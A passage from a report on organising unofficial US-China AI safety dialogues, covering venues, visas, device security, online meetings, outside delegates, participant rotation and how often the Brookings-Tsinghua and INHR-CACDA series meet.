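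The military AI dialogue in Thailand, almost certainly the INHR-CACDA series, met in May 2024, around the time the two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva. Its participants asked DefenseScoop not to publish anything until they had finished. In Thailand they could meet quietly, away from both capitals and the reporters covering Geneva. But meeting in a third country doesn't keep spies out, and one of the Americans assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information about them.

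A neutral venue can't make up for poor preparation either. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the two sides used the Geneva talks to complain about each other's conduct.

### Five places compared

The table applies Jones's tests to five likely choices. The entry rules it lists are for short visits on ordinary passports. Governments can change these rules with little notice, so organisers should check with the embassies before booking.

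| Place | Neutral ground | Entry | Comfort and informal talk | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Fairly good relations with both governments | Neither side needs a visa | Everyone can stay in one hotel, but Americans have a long flight | The host state could still listen in |
| Switzerland | Fairly good relations with both governments | Chinese participants need a Schengen visa; Americans don't | Good hotels at high prices, with many diplomats nearby | Geneva attracts foreign intelligence services |
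| Thailand | US treaty ally with close ties to China | Neither side needs a visa | A resort keeps the group together, but Americans have a long flight | Fighting near the Cambodian border in 2025 |
| Beijing or Shanghai | China controls entry and could easily listen in | Americans need a visa or must qualify for visa-free transit | Chinese participants may go home after the last session | Exit bans and device inspections |
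| Washington | The United States controls entry and could easily listen in | Chinese participants need a visa and may face long checks | American participants may go home after the last session | Visa refusals and device searches |

Singapore looks like the best choice for a new series that needs to meet soon, because visa delays can't keep participants from attending. Switzerland is better when participants also want to see diplomats or attend a UN meeting. Comfort depends more on the hotel than on the country, but participants are more likely to spend their evenings together in a third country than in either capital, where some of them could go home.

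Americans can also enter China without a visa if they are in transit to a third country or region. Shanghai Municipal Government's *240-hour visa-free transit policy* (2026) covers 57 countries, including the United States, and allows stays of up to ten days. Travellers need a confirmed onward ticket, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China adds Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam to 240-hour visa-free transit program* (2026). Someone flying from New York to Shanghai can qualify by going on to Tokyo, but not by flying straight back. This is a useful fallback when a visa is late, though participants should ask the Chinese partner to confirm that the transit rules cover the meeting.

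Official travel advice can also keep people away. In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its warning for mainland China to the second of four levels, but still warned of exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country, sometimes because of a dispute or investigation involving someone else. In April 2025 China's culture and tourism ministry told Chinese tourists to weigh the risks of visiting the United States. A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. If that advice still holds, meeting in Washington could exclude the people an AI safety dialogue most needs, even if they could all get US visas.

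### What does a home venue add?

The best reason to meet in China is that visitors can see people who would not fly to Singapore for an unofficial meeting. Around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Andrew Yao and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were there too. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. *Special Edition* describes these meetings. It also lists a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the signatories of that week's International Dialogues statement.

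Younger staff benefit most from a meeting in their own city. A laboratory can send a junior model tester across Shanghai for an afternoon, but a week abroad costs money, may need official approval and takes the tester away from work. Some do travel, and the Tsinghua centre's delegation to Geneva in June 2026 included a doctoral researcher, according to CISS (2026).

One trip can sometimes cover both a dialogue and official meetings. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its annual security dialogue in the southern province of Guizhou in October 2025, and its delegation also met senior Chinese officials. Keeping the two separate lets participants talk without officials in the room and then take questions or proposals to government.

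The host has more control over what the public learns from such meetings. Readers of the official accounts of Hinton's conversations with Chen and Long learn that everyone favoured safety and cooperation, but not which AI risks they discussed. This is good publicity for the hosts but gives other researchers very little information.

People may speak just as freely in the other side's country. Samm Sacks told KPBS that the discussions she attended in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026 were "very substantive", which is a good reason not to rule out China as a venue. She didn't compare them with meetings elsewhere, so her account doesn't show whether people would have said more in Singapore.

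The best venue in the United States depends on whom the Chinese participants need to meet. Washington makes sense if they hope to see Treasury officials or congressional staff. San Francisco would usually be better if they need to meet the people who test the most advanced models, because an engineer there could join for two hours without asking an employer for several days off.

### When should the two sides take turns?

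The National Committee's digital economy dialogue met in Suzhou in 2023, Washington in 2024 and Beijing in 2025. Each side had more participants when it hosted, so taking turns lets both include people who rarely travel.

Alternating hosts works well when both delegations can get visas and each wants to meet people in the other's country. Visas seem harder to get for meetings in the United States. In an October 2025 agreement, both delegations to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue asked Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors, and to avoid "unjustified" refusals. The agreement doesn't give the number of refusals. Visa problems also kept some participants from Pugwash meetings during the Cold War.

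If American participants keep going to Beijing while Chinese participants can't get into the United States, the Americans may start to look like petitioners. The conveners can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a third country where the meeting will move if participants can't get visas. They should make a hotel reservation there that they can cancel without losing much money.

A new group should probably meet in a third country first. Once participants know each other, a visit to either side's capital is less likely to turn into a tour of ministries with little time for discussion. Alternating between the two capitals isn't essential, though. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had reached its fourteenth round by February 2026 while relying on meetings in third countries and online.

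### Phones and laptops

US border officers can search a traveller's phone or laptop without a warrant, and a foreign visitor who refuses may be denied entry. In China, rules in force since July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices. Wherever the dialogue meets, a participant may also lose a device or leave it in a hotel room.

The safest approach is to bring very little. Conveners can lend participants a laptop and phone containing only the agenda and public papers, and print anything the group needs to read together. Participants shouldn't plug in memory sticks they receive as gifts. After the trip, the conveners' technical staff can wipe the borrowed devices, and participants can change any passwords they used.

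Lending laptops also reduces a legal risk for Americans. Taking controlled technical data into China can count as an export even if the traveller never opens the file. An engineer may not remember everything on a work laptop, so leaving it at home is easier than checking every folder.

Everyone who enters the meeting room should follow the same rule, such as leaving phones and smart watches in lockers outside. If only the Chinese participants had to hand over their phones, the organisers would be treating them as suspects. Someone could still hide a recorder or remember what was said, so participants shouldn't reveal anything that would do serious harm if a government heard it.

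### Can the group meet online instead?

An online meeting needs no flights, hotels or visas, and the conveners can arrange one within days. It suits clear tasks, such as revising a glossary, agreeing on an agenda or comparing public reports of an AI accident. A specialist can also join for half an hour.

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams met online during the Covid pandemic. They had held their first round in October 2019, which gave them a few months to get to know each other before travel stopped. Chris Meserole told Brookings that this helped a great deal, because dinners and side conversations had already built some trust. A group that starts online doesn't have those relationships.

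People can still talk privately online, but they have to arrange it. At a hotel, an American can ask a Chinese colleague over coffee what a remark meant. Online, one of them has to send a message or ask for a breakout room, and either may suspect that someone is recording. Time zones also make long online meetings impractical. When Brookings held a public webinar with the Tsinghua team in January 2025, Jacquelyn Schneider joined from the American West Coast at 5:30 in the morning, when it was 9:30 at night in Beijing. People can manage those hours for a two-hour session, but not for a two-day dialogue.

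An online meeting isn't fully neutral either, since a company runs the platform and at least one government has power over that company. In 2020, US prosecutors accused a Zoom employee in China of helping to shut down meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square killings. The conveners should choose a platform that both sides can use legally and test it from both countries. They should assume that outsiders may be listening and save sensitive questions for in-person meetings.

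Mixing in-person and remote attendance is usually worse than choosing one. Remote participants miss the meals and struggle to interrupt, while the people in the room have to keep talking to a screen. If only one person can't travel, a short presentation by video followed by questions is enough.

### Hosts, facilitators and delegates from other countries

A third country can provide the venue, the person running the discussion or some of the participants. Organisers can choose any of these without the others. For example, an American and a Chinese institution can meet at a hotel in Singapore without inviting any Singaporeans, or ask a British mediator to run a meeting in Beijing.

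A third-country host may want something in return, such as publicity or a place in the talks. In Geneva in June 2026, CISS dealt with this by keeping its conversations separate. Its delegation met with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue on the same day, and talked to Swiss and Dutch officials during the same trip. The Swiss could learn about the Chinese experts' work without joining the US-China meeting.

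A third-country facilitator can point out misunderstandings without belonging to either delegation, but one outsider doesn't make the whole meeting neutral. Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, and the Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, organised a US-China security dialogue in Beijing in December 2025 that covered AI and nuclear security, among other subjects. CUSEF, the Hong Kong foundation that supported the event, reports that its president moderated several panels (CUSEF, 2025). Organisers who want an outsider for neutrality should check who will run each session.

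Citizens of some American allies can enter China more easily than Americans can. The Straits Times' *China extends visa-free policy to end-2028* lists 49 countries whose citizens can enter without a visa until the end of 2028, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The scheme covers exchange visits of up to 30 days but not work, and travellers should carry an invitation letter, according to City News Service's *China Extends Visa-Free Entry for 49 Countries Through 2028*. A paid facilitator should ask the Chinese partner whether paid facilitation counts as work.

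### The case for inviting other countries' experts

Guest and colleagues generally favour inviting delegates from other countries, even when the main aim is to improve safety in the United States and China. These delegates may bring knowledge that neither side has. They can also make the discussion feel less like a contest and protect participants from being accused at home of dealing with a rival. Other governments may also find the conclusions more legitimate.

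David Edelman told Brookings that people at the Geneva conference, especially those from poorer countries, felt that others were setting the rules on AI and wanted a say. Some wanted an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Edelman doubts that international organisations can keep up with the technology, and he expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront because those two countries have the most to gain and lose.

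Meserole favors starting with two countries because, he says, useful norms against the spread of nuclear weapons began between the superpowers and then reached other states. The 1963 test ban fits this only partly. Britain negotiated it alongside the United States and the Soviet Union, so the participation of an American ally did not prevent Moscow from agreeing. But France and China refused to sign, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. A small group may agree sooner, but the countries it leaves out can ignore the result.

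Adding countries makes agreement harder because there are more relationships to manage. Five delegations have ten relationships among them, compared with one when only the United States and China take part. Delegates from other countries will also have their own concerns, such as access to American models or the cost of Chinese ones, which may have little to do with safety.

The choice of delegates may also favour the United States. Guest and colleagues cite a count of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research. Seven were clear US allies, and the other three were the United States, China and India. If organisers invite the best-known experts without considering nationality, the Chinese participants may have to argue with several US-allied delegations at once. Inviting people from countries closer to China would correct this, but fewer of them may have the right expertise. The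 count dates from 2022 and is based on research papers, so it is of little use for assessing countries such as Singapore that matter in AI policy for other reasons.

Chinese participants may not always object to American allies. The National Committee's October 2025 agreement recommended inviting countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme AI risks. The UK and Canada are US allies, and most of the delegates who made the recommendation were Chinese. But the recommendation concerned wider international talks, so the same delegates might not have wanted British and Canadian experts in their own meeting.

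The topic should determine how many countries take part. A July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination included people from Asia, Europe, and North and South America. A wide group makes sense for accidents that could spread across borders, because a third country might notice the problem first. A session on how the United States and China should use their own incident channel needs only the two sides, at least until they have a draft.

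A convener can keep the core meeting bilateral and invite experts from other countries to a separate day before or after it. The American and Chinese partners should each approve the guest list, and neither should fill it with people who will support its position. If the experts find a flaw in the draft, the two delegations can fix it before they leave.

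## How often should the dialogue meet, and what keeps it going?

Someone has to set the date of the next meeting before the delegates leave. The organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and of the military AI series listed as INHR-CACDA in Founders Pledge's list of grants have done this for years, through a pandemic and changes of president.

### Brookings and Tsinghua, 2019 to 2026

Fu Ying of the Tsinghua centre and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, launched the series. The teams met for a day in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, list the four questions they discussed:

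- whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on their targets
- how to keep their use proportionate and under human oversight
- which data nobody should use to train them, or tamper with
- what the two countries should do about international norms

The teams kept this confidential until December 2020. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, remembers them waiting "a few years" before publishing anything, but Fu and Allen's essays came out 14 months after the first meeting. Much of the history of these dialogues comes from memories like his, so it helps to check them against dated documents.

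*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says that the teams held two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in US-China relations. It gives no dates for that period, but the numbering of the rounds roughly supports the claim. The third round was in October 2020 and the ninth in February 2024, so the teams met about every six or seven months. By the fourteenth round, in February 2026, the average gap since 2019 was just under six months. The gaps with known dates range from three to nine months.

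The series began in Trump's first term and has continued through Biden's term into Trump's second. It has also continued as participants changed jobs. Colin Kahl took over the American team in about 2023, and Meserole kept taking part after he left Brookings.

The two institutions also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, according to Xiao and Zhu. Rounds that serving officials attended were arguably Track 1.5, whatever the organisers called them. Keeping officials informed may have helped the series survive, because each government could find out what its experts were saying.

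Politics still slowed the work. Xiao and Zhu say the discussions "progressed haltingly". In January 2025, Xiao said at a Brookings webinar that the dialogue became harder as sanctions increased.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took years to produce their glossary. Xiao said they drew encouragement from the five officially recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The teams discussed their first six terms in February 2024, six months before their own glossary came out.

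Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The first six entries only compare the two governments' published definitions, so the teams may have reached consensus on what to print without using the words in the same way.

Ryan Hass calls the dialogue's progress "very jagged", and the published agreements support that description. After three meetings, the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight or control. After nine meetings, Brookings listed the same two points in nearly the same words. It added that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the teams needed a glossary.

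The nuclear point was a real addition, and Biden and Xi endorsed it that November, but the teams weren't the first to think of it. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions.

Another idea, grading weapons by their level of automation, made less progress. In 2020 the Chinese team proposed a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated. In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu were still suggesting a similar scale as a subject for future research.

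### INHR-CACDA and its four themes

This series is harder to follow because sources name different hosts. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) calls it the "INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue", after its co-host, the Center for a New American Security. It brings together Americans, Chinese and a third group from countries such as India, Russia and France. The document doesn't mention CACDA, the Chinese arms control association. DefenseScoop names no institution, but its account matches on the subjects and the May 2024 meeting in Thailand.

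One of the experts suggested AI as a topic in about 2018. By about 2020, the group was writing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It needed the definitions first, because two countries can both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" while meaning different weapons.

The resulting code may be the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, a draft that came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. The participants wanted to find common limits, away from their governments' public positions, before these weapons became too common to restrict. If this is the same code, the series has also continued after a change of convener.

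The role-play in which a faulty algorithm killed another country's pilot then showed the group that a code requiring commanders to keep control of their weapons couldn't prove a death was an accident. The group therefore moved on to testing.

This took nearly two years. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices that the experts completed that December. The practices include testing a system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, and repeating the checks when its surroundings change significantly.

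The experts also returned to the problem of the dead pilot, and suggested that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents. A longer text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out what the standards might cover:

- which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and whether the investigation should stay within one country
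- how investigators would get access to secret information and protect it
- how the owner would fix the system
- how much the owner would tell others

Most of these are questions that the experts left for governments to answer. They are still much more useful to an official than a statement that military AI should be safe, because they show what a negotiation would have to settle.

The fourth theme was AI with chemical and biological weapons. The earlier work on testing prepared the group for this theme, but a participant told DefenseScoop that the group chose it partly because language models and biological design tools (AI models that help design proteins and other molecules) were improving. Experts on weapons testing don't necessarily know much about pathogens, so the series set up a separate working group in May 2024, seven months before the testing paper was ready.

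That group met in Thailand, the United States and online, then at conferences in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025. Its work led to 20 recommendations, which Chinese, American and Indian experts launched at the UN in Geneva on 12 December 2025, according to INHR's event notice, *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025).

Several recommendations carry over ideas from the testing paper. For example, the experts want governments to have AI models tested for dangerous biological abilities, using safe substitute experiments so that nobody has to make a dangerous organism. They also want each government to name an office as its technical contact for other governments. By then, the experts had almost stopped addressing chemical weapons.

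Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including four based wholly or partly in China. INHR notes that not every participant agrees with all of them.

*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, a China-US Focus (2024) commentary, argues that unofficial talks on military AI work best when they focus on practice instead of principles. This series supports that view, but its participants spent the first years on definitions and a code, and the practical work might have failed without that earlier work.

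### What gets people to the next meeting?

By contrast, China suspended official channels after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. Kimmel recalls similar pullbacks after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 had no second round.

A government that wants to show its anger gains less by cancelling an unofficial meeting of professors than a meeting of generals, because few people would notice. Beijing could still have kept its experts at home after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so if it let them continue, it probably thought the contact was useful.

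Beijing may prefer to discuss some subjects in Track 2 dialogues. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's AI centre recalls that the Pentagon twice asked to discuss military AI with the Chinese military, and that the Chinese side refused both times to put it on the agenda.

Six practices seem likely to make meetings routine. The evidence for them varies.

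| Practice | Brookings-Tsinghua | INHR-CACDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the next date before parting | Often meets in Munich in February | Unclear |
| A standing secretariat on each side | Tsinghua has had an expert group on AI since 2019; Brookings staff run the American side | INHR and CNAS; the Chinese side is unclear |
| Work between sessions | Memos, scenarios and a glossary | Draft standards and a biology working group |
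| Money for several years | Minderoo Foundation, from 2020 or earlier to at least 2025 | Founders Pledge, for an unknown period |
| A written record | Glossary and reports to both governments | Testing practices, biology recommendations and probably the draft code |
| An agreed response to a crisis | Moved online in 2020, but perhaps without a plan | Unclear |

Setting the next meeting's date early takes little effort and probably prevents a lot of drift. If a meeting ends without a date for the next one, someone has to propose it later, and during a quarrel neither side may want to look eager. An annual event such as the Munich Security Conference helps because people already have the date in their calendars. In January 2025, Kahl announced that the next round would take place there a month later, just after Trump's inauguration.

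A secretariat can be one or two people at each institution, as long as arranging the dialogue is part of their job. They keep the contact list, chase late drafts and know whom to call about visa problems. If only one side has such a person, the other side tends to leave its work until the week before the meeting.

Jacquelyn Schneider says the American and Chinese teams took turns writing the scenarios. This gave each side work to do between meetings, and its choice of scenarios showed what it worried about. The biology working group saved on travel by meeting at conferences its members could attend anyway.

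Fu and Allen named Minderoo as one of the organisers in 2020, and Kahl thanked it in 2025 for making the dialogue possible. It isn't clear whether Minderoo promised several years of funding at the start or renewed it each year. A multi-year promise would be better for the organisers, because they could set a date without first checking whether they can pay for the meeting.

Most meetings need only a short private note recording what the group agreed on, what it disagreed about and who will do what. Newcomers can read the notes instead of asking the group to repeat earlier discussions.

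The conveners can agree on a short crisis plan while relations are calm. For example, the two secretariats could promise to speak within a week of any suspension of official talks. The plan could also let either side postpone a meeting once, by up to three months, without giving a reason, while the working groups continue online. A Chinese host under pressure to cancel could then postpone instead, and nobody would have to treat the delay as an insult.

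These practices don't guarantee that a dialogue will last. The US Defense Department funded nuclear dialogues for years, and they met regularly with many returning participants, but they still declined. Judging these practices by the two AI series may also make them look more effective than they are, because organizers rarely publish accounts of how they ran dialogues that collapsed after two meetings.

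### Four meetings with twelve people a side

Organisers also have to decide how many participants to replace at each meeting. Guest and colleagues describe a tradeoff between creating more relationships through new participants and stronger ones through repeated meetings. They expect the right balance to vary.

With twelve people on each side, a meeting brings together 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of one American and one Chinese participant. Four meetings provide 4 × 144 = 576 encounters, whoever attends. The organisers can only choose how many of these are first meetings between two people and how many are repeats.

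| Who attends the four meetings | People per side | Different pairs | Meet at least twice | Meet at least three times | Meet four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same twelve | 12 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| The longest-serving third leaves each time | 24 | 384 | 160 | 32 | 0 |
| Eight stay throughout, with four new guests each time | 24 | 384 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Twelve new people each time | 48 | 576 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

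You can check the second row by dividing the 24 people on each side into six groups of four, in the order they leave. The first group attends only the first meeting, the second attends the first two, and the third the first three. The fourth attends the last three, the fifth the last two, and the sixth only the last. Matching the six American groups with the six Chinese ones gives 36 combinations, of which 24 share at least one meeting. Each combination contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so 384 pairs meet at least once. Ten combinations share at least two meetings (160 pairs), and two of those share three (32 pairs).

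The plans in the second and third rows bring in the same number of new people and create the same number of pairs. When the longest-serving third leaves, many pairs get to know each other a little, whereas when the same eight people from each side stay throughout, 64 pairs get to know each other well and every other pair meets only once.

The nuclear dialogues suggest that the second plan replaces people too quickly for a group that meets every six months. Each person would attend at most three meetings and leave after about a year, but trust took three to five years to develop in the nuclear series. An organiser could instead keep a core of eight people, or replace a third of the group every second year.

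Both sides need to follow the plan. If the Chinese side sends the same twelve people to all four meetings and the American side sends twelve new ones each time, each of the 576 cross-national pairs meets only once, and the two sides build no lasting relationships.

The count gives every encounter equal weight, though some are clearly worth more than others. Two engineers who spend an evening arguing about a test may learn more than two diplomats who sit in the same room four times. The count also leaves out relationships within each delegation. It is most useful as a check on a guest list, not as a score to maximise.

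### Once a year, twice a year or when something happens?

The digital economy dialogue meets about once a year. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes four days in Beijing in which the two sides reviewed what both governments had done over the past year, then drafted recommendations. A yearly meeting suits this work because few laws or trade rules change every month.

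AI changes faster. Suppose some measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months. It would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six months, and 8 between annual meetings. During the two years that the military AI group typically spent on one document, it would grow by a factor of 64.

An eightfold rise in one measure doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, or last year's whole agenda out of date. A definition of "human control" will probably stay useful for years, but a list of things that models can't yet do may be wrong by the next meeting. This is a reason to write proposals that don't depend on what models can do now. For example, a group could recommend that governments warn each other when a model passes an agreed test, and that they let technical staff update the test.

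A group that already meets regularly is in a better position to arrange a call within days of a serious AI accident than one that meets only when something happens. Meeting only in response to events gives the group a fresh subject each time, but the same event may stop people from attending. After an accident, officials may tell participants to stay at home, company lawyers may forbid their engineers to speak, and people who have never met would have to discuss who was to blame.

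Two in-person meetings a year is a sensible default for a dialogue on AI safety. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have roughly kept to that pace, and the China-Europe series also held four dialogues over two years. In Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the hosts recommend continuing regular expert exchanges. Meeting four times a year would double the cost, and busy people would probably start sending deputies. Instead, a small working group can meet online every month or two to keep up with the technology.

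Organizers can set the exact dates around the official calendar. If the two governments plan to discuss AI incidents in November, an unofficial meeting in early October gives participants time to brief officials beforehand. If participants met in December, they could only comment on what the officials had done.

### When routine becomes ritual

Organisers of regular meetings can drift into treating the next meeting as the goal without meaning to, though David Edelman told Brookings that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake. The same delegates then return, read similar statements and agree that further dialogue is important. Their institutions list the meeting in their annual reports, and the donor hears how many rounds have been held.

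The Brookings-Tsinghua record gives this objection some support. In 2024 the teams repeated their 2020 agreements on international law and human oversight almost word for word. Their third agreement in 2020 was to hold further dialogues. The repetition has a reasonable defence, since two sides that have agreed on a sentence may not want to reopen it, and the teams were working on the glossary in the meantime.

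Others defend routine meetings by saying that the channel is valuable even when nothing happens. An existing channel can matter in a crisis such as the 2020 invasion scare in the South China Sea, when worried Chinese officials reportedly sent signals through unofficial dialogues. But the channel also needs testing. Organisers could run a short exercise once a year in which each side tries to get an invented message to a named official at home, and record how long it takes.

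It is hard to tell when a dialogue has become a ritual, because progress is uneven and even a good series will have flat meetings. If one meeting in three produces something useful in a healthy series, two meetings in a row will be flat 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), so closing the series after two flat meetings would often be a mistake. Four in a row will be flat about 20% of the time in that series, compared with about 66% in a failing series where only one meeting in ten is useful.

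These rates are invented, and real meetings aren't independent, since one political crisis can spoil several in a row. The calculation still suggests that two flat meetings are a reason to ask questions, and four (two years at the usual pace) are a reason for a proper review. The conveners should agree on the review date at the start, preferably a few months before the grant ends. They could ask:

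1. What can participants explain about the other side's thinking that they couldn't explain two years ago?
2. Has any official asked the group a question or used something it wrote?
3. Who did any work between the last two meetings?
4. Has an official channel or another dialogue taken over the subject?
5. If the conveners cancelled the next meeting, who would complain, and why?

Someone other than the conveners should collect the answers, because the conveners' jobs may depend on what participants say. A former official from each country who has never attended the dialogue could interview participants separately in an afternoon or two.

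What to change depends on the answers. If participants have learned a lot but officials have heard nothing, the group needs better briefings or different people rather than a new subject. If nobody works between sessions, the organisers can try a smaller group with one document to finish. If the governments start defining AI incidents themselves, the group can offer them what it has written and move to another subject, as the military AI group moved from testing to biology.

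Some dialogue series should end even though they went well. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran a process on AI and nuclear command for experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) reports four in-person roundtables between 2022 and 2024, along with online conferences and talks with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. A fixed term like this lets donors and participants commit to something they know will end, and ending it doesn't require anyone to admit failure.

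Ending a series because of a political crisis is riskier, since the channel may be most useful then. If the two sides can't meet, they can suspend the large meetings and keep a quarterly call between the secretariats, which costs almost nothing. If they stop altogether, each institution should keep the contact list, the agreed texts and a note of the questions the group failed to answer. Somebody may want to restart the dialogue in three years, and these records would help them avoid repeating slow work such as the glossary, which took the last group much longer than three years to agree on.
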